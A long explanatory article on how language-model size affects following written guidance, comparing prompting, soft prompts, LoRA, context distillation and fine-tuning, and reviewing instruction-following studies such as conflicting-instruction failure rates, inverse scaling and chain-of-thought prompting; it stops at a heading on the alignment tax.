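# How Model Size Affects Following Distilled Guidance, and Prompting Compared with Fine-Tuning

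## Ways to give a language model a behaviour

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar products have broad abilities, so anyone who wants one to act in a particular way, such as following a company's customer service rules, has to add that behaviour. They can add it through the text the model receives, which is called prompting, or by training the model further, which is called fine-tuning and alters the model itself.

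The choice matters a lot to people who run small models, which are cheap and can fit on a laptop or a phone but are weaker than large ones. To try to make up for this, a large model or a human expert can work out how to do a job and pass the lessons down to the small model. Researchers disagree about whether small models can use such lessons as well as large ones, and about when to put the lessons in the prompt and when to train them in.

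### Parameters, tokens and context

A model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers whose values come from training. The term "weights" means nearly the same thing. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of Google DeepMind models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, usually shortened to 1B and 27B. In the common 16-bit format, each parameter takes two bytes, so the 4B model needs 8 GB of memory for its parameters alone.

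Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 262,000 entries for Gemma 3). The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, passes the vectors through its layers and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

The context is all the text the model currently has to work with: instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents. It is limited to 32,000 tokens for Gemma 3 1B and 128,000 for the larger sizes, and filling it uses memory and computation. With about 33,000 tokens of context, the 4B model needs 12.7 GB of memory instead of 8 GB. The context is lost when the conversation ends, without any change to the weights.

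### One rule, five ways

Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer customers and wants it to always check the order date before discussing a refund.

The simplest method is to write an instruction. The shop puts a sentence such as "Look up the date of the order before you discuss a refund" at the top of every conversation, usually in the system prompt, a standing text that customers do not see. The model itself does not change. The instruction takes up context in every conversation, which is trivial for a dozen words, but prompts grow longer in practice. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), an early study from Anthropic, used a standing prompt of 4,600 words, which took up more than half of the 8,192 tokens that its models could hold.

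The shop could also show the rule instead of stating it, by putting three or four sample conversations in the context. In each one, the assistant would ask for the order number, look up the date and only then talk about money. Examples take up more of the context than an instruction, and the model has to infer the rule from them. If every example involves shoes, the model can't tell from them whether the rule also covers lamps. Models sometimes generalise further than the examples warrant. Askell and colleagues used a prompt of 14 fictional conversations, none of which showed the assistant refusing to help with something dangerous, yet their models often avoided harmful behaviour. Chang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Prompting Methods for Large Language Models*, treat instructions and demonstrations as components of a single prompt. In-context learning, in the broad sense, is the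 change in behaviour that either of them causes while the weights stay fixed.

A soft prompt is a short series of vectors placed before the input, where a written instruction would go. Since the model turns tokens into vectors anyway, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, searched directly for vectors that make the right answers more probable. The shop would need a collection of correctly handled conversations. Training then adjusts the vectors step by step to reproduce those conversations, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. For an 11-billion-parameter model, a soft prompt five tokens long contains only 20,480 numbers.

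Nobody can read those numbers, though. Lester and colleagues looked up the real words nearest to their learned vectors and could make no sense of them, apart from words they had used to initialise the vectors. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which Chang and colleagues give as the reason research on soft prompts slowed once many leading models came without public weights.

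Fine-tuning uses the same kind of training conversations and changes the weights. In full fine-tuning every parameter can move, and the shop ends up with a complete new copy of the model. Training is also hungry for memory, typically 12 to 20 times as much as the weights themselves take up, according to Lialin, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Down to Scale Up*. A popular way round this is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original weights and trained only a small correction to some of them. If W₀ is a matrix of original weights, the adapted model uses

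W = W₀ + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. A 12,288 by 12,288 matrix, the scale of those in OpenAI's GPT-3, has about 151 million entries. If B has four columns and A four rows (a rank of 4), the two together have about 98,000. Hu and colleagues cut the file for each new task from 350 GB to 35 MB this way. The shop can also add BA into W₀ once and for all, after which the model runs exactly as fast as before and the rule costs nothing per use.

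Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, but falls behind when the data exceed the capacity of the small matrices it adds. The data needed to teach a refund rule are far below that limit.

Context distillation trains the effect of a written instruction into a model's weights. The shop runs the model with the instruction in its context and records the outputs, then trains the model to produce the same outputs without the instruction. The prompted model is the teacher and the unprompted one is the student, and both can start from the same weights. Askell and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning on the text of the prompt itself and found distillation more beneficial. The refund case suggests why, since a model trained on the sentence about order dates becomes more likely to write that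 sentence, but not necessarily more likely to look up a date.

*Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) later treated a fixed prompt as one special case of a more general procedure, and *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) applied the idea to system prompts and to lessons from earlier attempts at problems. The method differs from other fine-tuning in where the training data come from, but the shop still ends up with a LoRA file or a full copy of the model.

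| Method | What the shop stores | What changes in the model | Extra cost per use | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A sentence | Nothing | A few tokens | Yes |
| Worked examples | Several conversations | Nothing | Often hundreds of tokens | Yes, but the rule is implicit |
| Soft prompt | Thousands of numbers | Nothing | A few positions in the context | No |
| LoRA | Small added matrices | A correction to some weights | None once merged | No |
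| Full fine-tuning | A new copy of the model | Potentially every weight | None | No |
| Context distillation | A LoRA file or a new copy | Some or all weights | None once merged | Only the original instruction |

Because a written instruction is readable, it is also easy to change. If the shop decides next month that the delivery date matters most, somebody can edit the instruction in a minute, whereas a trained model needs new data and another round of training. A main argument in *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) for keeping knowledge explicit is that people can inspect it, correct one item at a time and move it to a different model. After context distillation, the old instruction still records what the shop wanted, but it doesn't prove that the trained model behaves that way.

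### Distilled behavioural knowledge

So far the rule has come from a manager, but it could also come from experience. Distilled behavioural knowledge means lessons about how to act, condensed from a stronger model, past runs or experts into a short text or a training set. It becomes written guidance when it is supplied as text in the model's context. One common form is a skill, a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can load for a class of tasks. An agent is a model that uses tools over many steps.

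In ordinary distillation, a student model learns to copy a teacher model's answers by training on them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a software repair to show that strategy can be transferred too. An agent has to adapt a program to a new version of a library. It reproduces the failure, replaces the outdated command everywhere, discovers that this breaks something else, undoes the change, makes a narrow fix and runs all the tests. The finished patch is useless in any other program, but the strategy can be reused. The strategy is to reproduce the failure first, keep edits local, test narrowly and then broadly, and roll back when something breaks.

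A student can keep that strategy in its weights, in a skill, or in the ordinary software that controls its steps. Luo and colleagues require the strategy to be stored, so they do not count an instruction that disappears when the conversation ends as distillation. Copying answers and transferring know-how are less distinct than the example suggests, since a student that imitates enough repairs may also learn the strategy.

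Behavioural knowledge also differs from factual knowledge. Gao and colleagues borrow a scheme from educational research that divides knowledge into facts, concepts, procedures, and knowledge about knowledge, such as which strategy suits which situation. The shop's 30-day limit on returns is a fact, while having the assistant check the date first is a procedure. In a similar rule from Gao and colleagues, a shopping agent whose checkout request times out after payment should check the order history before trying again.

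Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on obscure facts and found that accuracy rises with the logarithm of the parameter count, and that newer models do not do detectably better than older ones of the same size. A model has to store facts it cannot derive, at roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Li argues that skills such as reasoning and following instructions are different, because better training lets a model perform them with fewer parameters. If so, a small model's patchy knowledge is weak evidence about its ability to follow a procedure, though the model might still fail to follow one for other reasons.

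Condensing a record of past attempts also loses detail. *Procedural Memory Distillation* (2026) describes a chemistry question on which a model miscounted the atoms in a molecule written in a compact notation. A general habit for parsing the notation can help with molecules the model has not seen, but it leaves out most of the detail in the full record, which is faithful but only helps with that molecule.

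### What counts as small

There is no agreed size below which a language model counts as small. In October 2018 the largest model of the now-standard Transformer design had about 350 million parameters, as Lialin and colleagues recall, and a phone can now run one several times that size. *Less Is More* (2026), on language models inside a mobile app, sets the limit for small models at 3 billion. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, sets it at about 20 billion, and *How Small is Enough?* (2025) includes any model that runs on a home graphics card. Sood and Savelka (2026), in *Punching Above Their Weight*, list ranges from other papers of 100 million to 5 billion, 1 to 9 billion, and up to 30 billion. Most of these definitions are based on the machine that has to run the model, which varies. Here, a small model is one with up to about 10 billion parameters.

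Parameter counts are also hard to compare between models. Gemma 3 1B uses 302 million parameters for the table that turns tokens into vectors. Askell and colleagues leave that table out when they state a model's size, so they would call Gemma 3 1B a 0.7B model. Other models use only part of their network for each token. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) includes one with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. That model's test results are close to those of an ordinary 14B model in the same family.

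Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, points out that companies almost always keep the parameter counts of their commercial models secret, so nobody can hold size constant when comparing them with open models. Outsiders can estimate the counts, but Li's method is uncertain by about a factor of three in either direction, so a model estimated at 20 billion parameters could have 7 billion or 60 billion. For commercial models, it is safer to refer to a company's smaller and larger product tiers.

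Models of different sizes also usually differ in how they were trained. Google DeepMind trained Gemma 3 1B on 2 trillion tokens and the 27B model on 14 trillion. Alibaba put its flagship Qwen3 models through four stages of training after pretraining, and gave the lightweight models a shorter distillation process using larger ones. Differences between small and large models in these families therefore partly reflect differences in training. By contrast, Askell and colleagues trained seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on the same 400 billion tokens, which makes their older results easier to interpret.

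How much the training method matters probably depends on what one measures. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compared Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta made by cutting down a larger model and then distilling, with a model of similar size and design trained from scratch. It found that distillation had no measurable effect on how the models internally represent true and false statements.

### Score, gain and adherence

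Suppose the shop tests two models on 100 refund requests. The small one resolves 40 correctly without the written rule and 60 with it, and the large one goes from 80 to 90. Which benefits more from guidance? The large model has the higher score. The small model has the larger gain, 20 percentage points against 10:

gain = score with guidance − score without guidance

But the large model had less room to improve, and normalised gain takes account of that:

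normalised gain = gain ÷ (100 − score without guidance)

By this measure the large model comes out ahead again, with 50% against 33%.

Real data can behave in much the same way. Sood and Savelka used LoRA to train Qwen3 models on five multiple-choice tests, with an output that scores each option instead of writing an answer. On average the 0.6B model gained 25.0 points and reached 76.8%, while the 8B model gained 9.2 points and reached 92.7%. The smallest model gained most and still finished last. Normalised, the two gains are nearly level, at 52% and 56%. (These are gains from training, not from text, but the arithmetic is the same.)

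The measured gain from training also depends on how the untrained model is scored. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a short passage, the untrained 8B model scored 80.1% when it named a letter and 55.2% when Sood and Savelka compared the probabilities of the endings themselves. The gain from training is 15.5 points measured from the first score and 40.4 from the second. Prompting can also lower scores. Askell and colleagues found that their long prompt typically made small models worse at language and coding tasks, while large ones performed about as well with it as without.

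None of these figures shows whether a model followed the guidance. *cotomi Act* (2026), on an agent that learns office work by watching people, reports the value of its "behavioral knowledge" as a change in success rate. That change is a gain, which could come from the agent following its scripts closely or from a useful hint in one of them. Adherence is a separate measure of how often the model follows the guidance. For the shop, it is the share of conversations in which the model looks up the date before it mentions a refund.

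A model can adhere to its guidance and still score badly, or score well without adhering to it. The assistant may look up the date every time and then miscount the days, or skip the check and guess right because most orders are recent. *Less Is More* gives examples from small models asked for JSON, a strict format for data. A model may translate the field names into another language, which breaks the format even if every value is correct. It may also return valid JSON with the wrong values.

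## Doing a task and obeying an instruction about it

Most tests cannot distinguish a model that follows instructions from one that ignores them. If a model is told to choose the correct answer and does, the instruction may have made no difference, since the model would probably have chosen that answer anyway. A test can distinguish the two by instructing the model to do something it would not normally do.

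Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave such instructions to five models in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, from 0.8B to 27B. The models answered multiple-choice questions, labelled texts as positive or negative, and solved arithmetic word problems. Each model was given every question first with an ordinary instruction and then with a conflicting one, which told it to pick a wrong option, give the opposite label, or return double the right number. Each task had three datasets and each instruction had three wordings. The results below are averages over the wordings.

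### The failure rate

The Instruction-Following Failure Rate, or IFFR, counts only the questions that a model has shown it can answer:

IFFR = questions answered correctly under both instructions ÷ questions answered correctly under the ordinary instruction

A model that answers correctly under the conflicting instruction has failed, because it was told to do something else. A failure rate of 0% is therefore perfect, and 100% means the conflicting instruction never changed a correct answer.

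Suppose a weak model solves 10 of 100 word problems. When asked to double its answers, it still gives the original number for 6 of those 10 and gets the other 90 wrong as before. A strong model solves 95 problems and leaves 5 of them undoubled. The weak model's IFFR is 6 ÷ 10, or 60%, while the strong model's is 5 ÷ 95, or about 5%. Counting undoubled answers over all 100 problems would hide this difference, because the totals are 6 and 5.

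Labeling mistakes can also make a model seem to ignore an instruction it is following. On one sentiment dataset, Qwen3.5 27B gave the true label 10% of the time when asked for the opposite one, yet its IFFR was under 3%. The model gets about one text in ten wrong even when asked for the true label, and when it reverses a wrong label, it gives the true one.

The table gives Farajidizaji and Raina's failure rates, in percent, for five of the nine datasets.

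| Model | RACE-M (reading) | ARC-Challenge (science) | Rotten Tomatoes (sentiment) | MAWPS (arithmetic) | MultiArith (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 95.72 | 79.75 | 93.57 | 60.83 | 60.69 |
| 2B | 97.97 | 92.06 | 84.14 | 24.21 | 21.51 |
| 4B | 80.74 | 36.06 | 36.83 | 25.23 | 19.91 |
| 9B | 25.09 | 20.06 | 49.92 | 4.19 | 5.19 |
| 27B | 4.15 | 0.53 | 8.63 | 5.61 | 17.73 |

The 0.8B model answers 70% of the RACE-M reading questions correctly, and when asked for wrong answers, it still gives nearly all of the same correct ones. The 27B model almost always complies.

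The improvement is uneven, though. The 2B model does worse than the 0.8B model on all three multiple-choice datasets, and the 9B model does worse than the 4B model on two of the three sentiment datasets. On MultiArith, the 27B model solves 97% of the problems, more than any other model, but its failure rate on the instruction is over three times that of the 9B model. This may be a quirk of the dataset, since MultiArith has only 180 problems and the 27B model's failure rate varies a lot with the wording (a standard deviation of 9 points). On the other two arithmetic datasets, its failure rate is below 6%.

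### What guessing would score

Some of these rates are hard to interpret without knowing what random guessing would score. If a model responds to the conflicting instruction by picking one of four options at random, it will pick the correct one 25% of the time, and that is its IFFR. With two labels, its IFFR is 50%. In arithmetic it is close to zero, since a random number is almost never the right answer.

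The small models scored far above the 25% expected from random guessing on RACE-M, so they were still choosing the correct option. The 27B model scored far below 25%, so it must have been systematically avoiding the correct option.

The 9B model's 25.09% is almost exactly what random guessing would produce, but the model might instead have obeyed on three-quarters of the questions and given the correct answer on the rest. Its 49.92% on Rotten Tomatoes is also close to chance, but the rate varied widely between wordings, with a standard deviation of 37 points, so the average probably combines wordings that worked with wordings that did not.

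The arithmetic results are least informative about small models. Any wrong number counts as compliance, so a model that makes a mistake in doubling the answer gets the same credit as one that doubles it correctly. The 0.8B and 2B models also solve so few MultiArith problems that their rates are based on about 16 and 11 questions.

### Do small models obey less?

The results show that a small Qwen3.5 model can be good at a task and still fail to follow an instruction that conflicts with it. They are not enough evidence to conclude that small models in general obey less.

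All five models come from one family, and Farajidizaji and Raina treat them as differing mainly in parameter count. But if Alibaba gave the small ones a shorter training process, as it did with Qwen3, part of the difference between the models comes from training.

The models also had little or no opportunity to write out their reasoning before answering. For multiple-choice questions, the experiment took whichever of A, B, C and D had the highest probability as the first token. For sentiment, it did the same with "positive" and "negative". This method, called closed-set decoding, guarantees a usable answer, but the model cannot first write that the answer is C and that it will therefore choose B. It has to find the correct answer and choose a different one in a single step. In arithmetic, the models could write more than one token, but the prompt asked for only the final answer. Qwen's reasoning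 mode, in which a model writes out its thinking first, was off throughout.

Larger models can do more computation per token, so they may have an advantage when answers are short. Reasoning before answering may not help the smallest models. Alibaba's Qwen team reports that on IFEval, a test of simple instructions such as a minimum word count, reasoning raises the 2B model's score from 61.2% to 78.6% but lowers the 0.8B model's from 52.1% to 44.0%.

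Finally, each task had only one kind of conflict, and it was a strange one, because few people want wrong answers from a language model. The shop's rule about checking the order date, by contrast, requires an extra step, which a model could take without changing how it usually answers.

### Overriding a habit

A common explanation for results like these is that small models cannot override a learned habit. Developers train models on large numbers of questions with correct answers, so picking the right option becomes the default. To pick a wrong option when told to, the model has to work out the right answer and then follow the instruction instead of the habit.

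The idea goes back at least to Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. They put examples with flipped labels in the context, so that good film reviews were marked negative and bad ones positive, then asked for labels on new texts and scored the answers against the true labels. A model that learns from the examples should therefore score well below 50%, while one that relies on the normal meaning of "positive" should score high. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models' accuracy barely changed, and the researchers concluded that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges with scale.

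That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002. The largest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion parameters, only fell to around chance. Wei and colleagues classed it as "small" because it behaved like the small models, which is partly circular. Their evidence from Google's PaLM models is stronger because they knew the models' sizes. Without further training, PaLM fell as low as 31%. After instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions, none of the PaLM models fell below chance, including the one with 540 billion parameters.

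So training could remove the ability without any change in size, and could also restore it. *Symbol tuning*, a follow-up method, fine-tunes a model on examples whose labels are arbitrary symbols, so it must learn what the labels mean from the context. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) found that this made instruction-tuned models much better at following flipped labels at every size tested, even though no training example had flipped labels.

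More recently, Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models between 1B and 12B, the sizes that matter here. The models were given up to eight examples, and none was reported to ever override the normal meaning of a label. However, the main measure counts only predictions that match both the true label and the flipped one. No prediction can match both, so the measure would be zero for any model.

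The accuracies in the same paper show that the models only partly followed flipped labels. Given eight film reviews with flipped labels as examples, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 37.4%, compared with 91.9% when the labels were correct, so it followed the flipped labels more often than not. The instruction-tuned version scored 47.4%, which fits the earlier finding about instruction tuning. Among the Gemma 3 models, the 1B scored 66.9%, the 4B 81.6% and the 12B 63.0%. The 4B model followed the flipped labels least, and there is no clear trend with size.

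### When larger models obey less

Larger models also learn habits more thoroughly, which may be why they are worse at overriding those habits on some tasks. This drop in performance as models grow is called inverse scaling.

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest to find such tasks, and gave prizes to 11 of 99 entries. They measured scale by the amount of computation used in training, which usually rises with parameter count. Several of the winning tasks are plain failures to follow instructions:

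- In Resisting Correction, the model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including a typo. Larger models were more likely to correct it.
- In Memo Trap, the model has to end a quotation with the word "heavy", and the quotation begins "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models tended to prefer "fonder".
- In Redefine, the prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. The largest model in every series did worse than the smallest.

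GPT-4 did worse on Memo Trap than every GPT-3 model. On Resisting Correction, fine-tuning models to follow instructions strengthened the trend in two of the model series. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt.

The trend does not always continue. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested still larger models on the contest's tasks and found that performance recovered on six of the eleven. With a single worked example added to the prompt, performance on every task was either flat or U-shaped as model size increased.

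Larger models may have both a stronger habit of completing the proverb and a greater ability to override it, which would reconcile these results. A very small model that never memorised the proverb has little to override. A larger one knows the proverb and completes it, while an even larger one may know it but still follow the instruction. The Qwen3.5 multiple-choice results follow a similar pattern, with failures rising from 0.8B to 2B and then falling. This explanation is a guess, because the IFFR measures failures but not their causes.

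Small models beat large ones on some ordinary questions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that models of up to 10B parameters did better than models of 70B or more on 115 of 1,485 problems (8%). On those problems, the small models averaged 66.1% and the large ones 41.5%. Selecting the problems where small models did better exaggerates the gap, but these problems are a nontrivial share of the test set.

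Whether a larger model does worse than a smaller one can also depend on how the models have to answer. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) tested models that take images as well as text, and examined 375 cases where a larger model had lost to a smaller one. When both could reason step by step, the larger model recovered 43.5% of the questions it had lost. The smaller model still had a clear advantage in a quarter of the cases.

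### Ordinary instructions

Small models do better on less contrary instructions. IFEval has about 500 prompts containing 25 kinds of instruction, such as writing more than 400 words or using a keyword three times, and a program checks the answers. Qwen reports 89.8% for Qwen3.5 4B and 91.5% for the 9B. On IFBench, a harder test of the same kind, they score 59.2% and 64.5%. The 0.8B and 2B models score much lower, at 21.0% and 41.3% with reasoning on.

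A good score on a standard instruction-following benchmark does not guarantee that a model will follow an instruction that conflicts with its usual behavior. The 4B model follows about nine in ten of the simple instructions in IFEval, but when asked for a wrong option on RACE-M, it failed to give one four times out of five. The settings differ, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Newer small models also outscore some older, larger ones. In the same comparison, a reasoning version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters scored 51.5% on IFBench, almost eight points below Qwen3.5 4B.

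Training makes a large difference even when size hardly varies. Liquid AI compared its own 1.2B model with four others of between 1B and 1.7B. On IFEval, Llama 3.2 1B scored 52.4%, Gemma 3 1B 63.3%, and Liquid AI's model 86.2%. Liquid AI chose the comparisons and has an interest in the outcome. Its scoring also differs from Qwen's, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. But a spread of 34 points among models of roughly the same size is too large to dismiss, and it is nearly as large as the difference between the smallest Qwen3.5 model and the 4B model.

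The effect of model size is less clear in tests that combine a question with an instruction. *KCIF* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) asked models to answer multiple-choice questions and alter the answer, for example by printing it in capitals or adding one to it. A model scored only if it knew the answer and applied the change correctly. The extra instruction lowered Qwen2.5 1.5B's score by an average of 33 points, from 36%, and Qwen2.5 72B's by 30, from 81%. The drops were similar in points, but the small model lost 90% of its score and the large one 37%.

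Which model lost more therefore depends on the measure, as with the gains from guidance. The relative loss seems more informative here, because the small model's score could hardly have fallen further. Some of that loss reflects a lack of skill, though, since reversing the letters of an answer is difficult for a model that reads text in multi-letter tokens, and a model may try to comply and fail.

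### Many instructions at once

Real prompts usually contain several instructions. Written guidance such as a skill can contain dozens, mostly meant to be compatible with each other and with the task. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested how well models follow several compatible instructions at once. They added between one and ten instructions to the same 216 writing tasks and used a program to check whether each instruction was followed.

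| Model | Follows a single instruction | Follows each of ten, on average | Follows all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 80% | 55% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 74% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95% | 75% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 21% |
| o3-mini (high reasoning) | 100% | 98% | 78% |

The sharp drop in the last column comes mostly from compounding failures on individual instructions. If a model follows each instruction 74% of the time, and its failures are independent, it follows all ten with a probability of 0.74^10, or about 5%. Gemma 2 9B's actual rate was 4%. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 20%, and the actual rate was 21%. Small differences in reliability on each instruction therefore become very large differences when a model has to follow all of them.

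The middle column is more useful for judging the effect of size. As the list grows, the 2B model loses 25 points, the 9B loses 17, the 72B loses 20, and the reasoning model loses almost none. Going from 2B to 9B helps a lot, but the 72B, which is from a different family, does no better than the 9B.

Results on one kind of instruction are a poor guide to results on another. On a second test, with rules about coding style, the order reversed. Given four rules at once, Gemma 2 2B followed all of them 36% of the time and the larger Gemma 2 9B only 10%. Given six rules, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model overall, followed all of them 1% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4o.

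Harada and colleagues deliberately chose instructions that could all be satisfied together. Instructions in real prompts are often less compatible, and Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, found that tension between instructions is an important reason performance falls as more are added. A model may therefore fail to follow a long list because the instructions conflict, even if it could follow each one alone.

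Large models have improved very quickly at following the longest lists of instructions. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. The best model included 68% of the words when given all 500. In 2026, Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year* repeated the test and found that newer frontier models included all 500. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. But including a word is an easy instruction, so these results are weak evidence of how well models follow rules that require judgement.

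There is less evidence on how smaller models handle such loads. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) gave GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's smaller product tiers, a meaningless text and a list of rules, each replacing one word with another. The model could handle about 37 rules before its accuracy fell below 95%, and about half as many when every word in the text needed replacing.

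## Prompts in words and model size

Before 2020, developers usually taught a language model a new task by fine-tuning it on thousands of labelled examples. GPT-3 made prompting a serious alternative, but its largest version had 175 billion parameters, and in the following years many people thought prompting needed a model of about that size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still says that in-context learning emerges at around 100 billion parameters. But the early results were more mixed than this view suggests, and many came from models that had not been trained to follow instructions.

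### Instructions and examples in GPT-3

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and tested each in three settings. In the zero-shot setting, the model got only an instruction. The one-shot setting added one worked example, and the few-shot setting added as many as would fit in the context, typically 10 to 100.

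Scores rose with size in all three settings, and the gaps between them often grew too. Brown and colleagues suggested that larger models might be better at learning from their context. The table shows zero-shot and then few-shot scores, in percent, on four of their tests. SuperGLUE is a set of language-understanding tests, TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions, and in LAMBADA the model predicts the last word of a passage.

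| Model | SuperGLUE | TriviaQA | LAMBADA | Two-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 40.6 → 50.2 | 4.2 → 7.0 | 42.7 → 22.0 | 0.7 → 2.0 |
| 1.3B | 49.6 → 60.0 | 19.7 → 32.1 | 63.6 → 57.0 | 0.9 → 4.5 |
| 13B | 54.4 → 66.9 | 41.8 → 57.5 | 72.5 → 81.3 | 15.4 → 55.5 |
| 175B | 58.2 → 73.2 | 64.3 → 71.2 | 76.2 → 86.4 | 76.9 → 100.0 |

On SuperGLUE, the gain from examples grows from about 10 points for the smallest model, which has 125M parameters, to 15 for the largest. But the smallest model's gain is evidence against the idea that in-context learning needs 100 billion parameters.

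On TriviaQA, the 13B model gained more than twice as many points as the 175B model, and its normalised gain was also larger (27% against 19%). The gain on addition was also largest at 13B, because the 175B model could already solve most of the problems without examples.

The LAMBADA results are the most worrying for anyone who wants to prompt a small model. Adding examples to the prompt halved the 125M model's score and lowered the 1.3B model's, but raised the largest model's by 10 points.

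Some of the gains probably have little to do with learning a task. One SuperGLUE test has three possible answers, so random guessing would score about 33%. The 125M model scored 0% on it without examples and 42.9% with 32. Most of that improvement could come from learning the answer format.

### Reasoning before answering

Examples that gave only a question and its answer did little to help large models solve problems that take several steps. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added the working to each example. In one problem, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The worked answer shows that the two cans hold six balls, and that five plus six is eleven, before giving the total. A model that continues the pattern writes out its own working before it answers.

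Chain-of-thought examples help only if the reasoning comes before the answer. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, Google's LaMDA 137B solved 6.5% with ordinary examples and 14.3% with chain-of-thought examples. When the examples put the reasoning after the answer, it solved 6.1%. It solved 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning, so the benefit did not come merely from producing more tokens.

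Small models did not benefit on these problems.

| Model | GSM8K, ordinary examples | GSM8K, chain-of-thought examples |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 8B | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA 68B | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| PaLM 8B | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM 62B | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The smaller models wrote fluent reasoning that made no sense, and often did worse than when they answered directly. Wei, Wang and colleagues concluded that the method helps only models with around 100 billion parameters.

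The paper's own results suggest a lower and less definite threshold. With chain-of-thought prompting, PaLM 62B tripled its score on GSM8K. Even PaLM 8B improved on some easier tasks, rising from 4.2% to 15.8% on MultiArith and from 55.1% to 75.2% when judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible. An 8B model in 2022 could use a chain of thought if it could do the individual steps.

The figure of 100 billion nonetheless became a rule of thumb. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) classed a prompting method as "emergent" if it had no effect or was harmful until models reached a certain scale, and gave chain of thought as an example. *Reasoning with Language Model Prompting* (2022), a survey, repeated the threshold but speculated that the quality of the training data also mattered.

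*Emergent Abilities* also stated the threshold as an amount of training computation, about 10²³ arithmetic operations, which has quite different implications for small models. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token:

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

By this formula, an 8B model reaches 10²³ operations after about 2 trillion tokens. Google DeepMind later trained the 1B version of Gemma 3 on that many tokens. If computation is what matters, a small model can cross the threshold by training on more tokens.

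### A long prompt on seven sizes of model

In Anthropic's 2021 study, Askell and colleagues used a 4,600-word prompt of sample conversations in which the assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. The prompt was meant to convey a general manner, which is closer to behavioural guidance than a trivia test is. They tried it on all seven of their models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

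They defined an aligned model as one that is helpful, honest and harmless, and wrote about 200 test questions, each with a better and a worse reply. The models did not have to write anything. For each reply, the researchers calculated

log [P(reply given the question) ÷ P(reply)]

which measures how much more probable the reply becomes when the question comes before it. A model was right if the better reply had the higher value. Dividing by the reply's ordinary probability is useful when one reply is much longer than the other, since any long text is improbable.

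Larger models did somewhat better even without the prompt, partly because the questions also tested ability. With the prompt, scores were higher and improved more with size. Scores on the questions about avoiding harm improved too.

Two other tests initially showed the opposite trend. One of them, TruthfulQA, consists of questions chosen so that larger models do worse. After context distillation of the prompt, the largest models improved slightly, and larger models seemed to become more accurate than smaller ones.

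The other test measured toxicity. Without the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic continuations of a given text. When the given text was toxic, the prompt reduced toxicity more in larger models, and the larger reductions appeared at about 12B parameters. However, small models had less toxicity to remove, and an automated classifier scored the toxicity.

Askell and colleagues also had people chat with pairs of models and choose the better reply, about 6,000 times. People preferred larger models up to 13B, but rated the 13B and 52B models about equally. The researchers suspected that the raters, who had an incentive to work quickly, could not tell the two apart. We can learn little from these ratings about what the prompt added, because the comparison included no completely unprompted models, which would rarely have kept to the format of a dialogue.

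### The alignment tax

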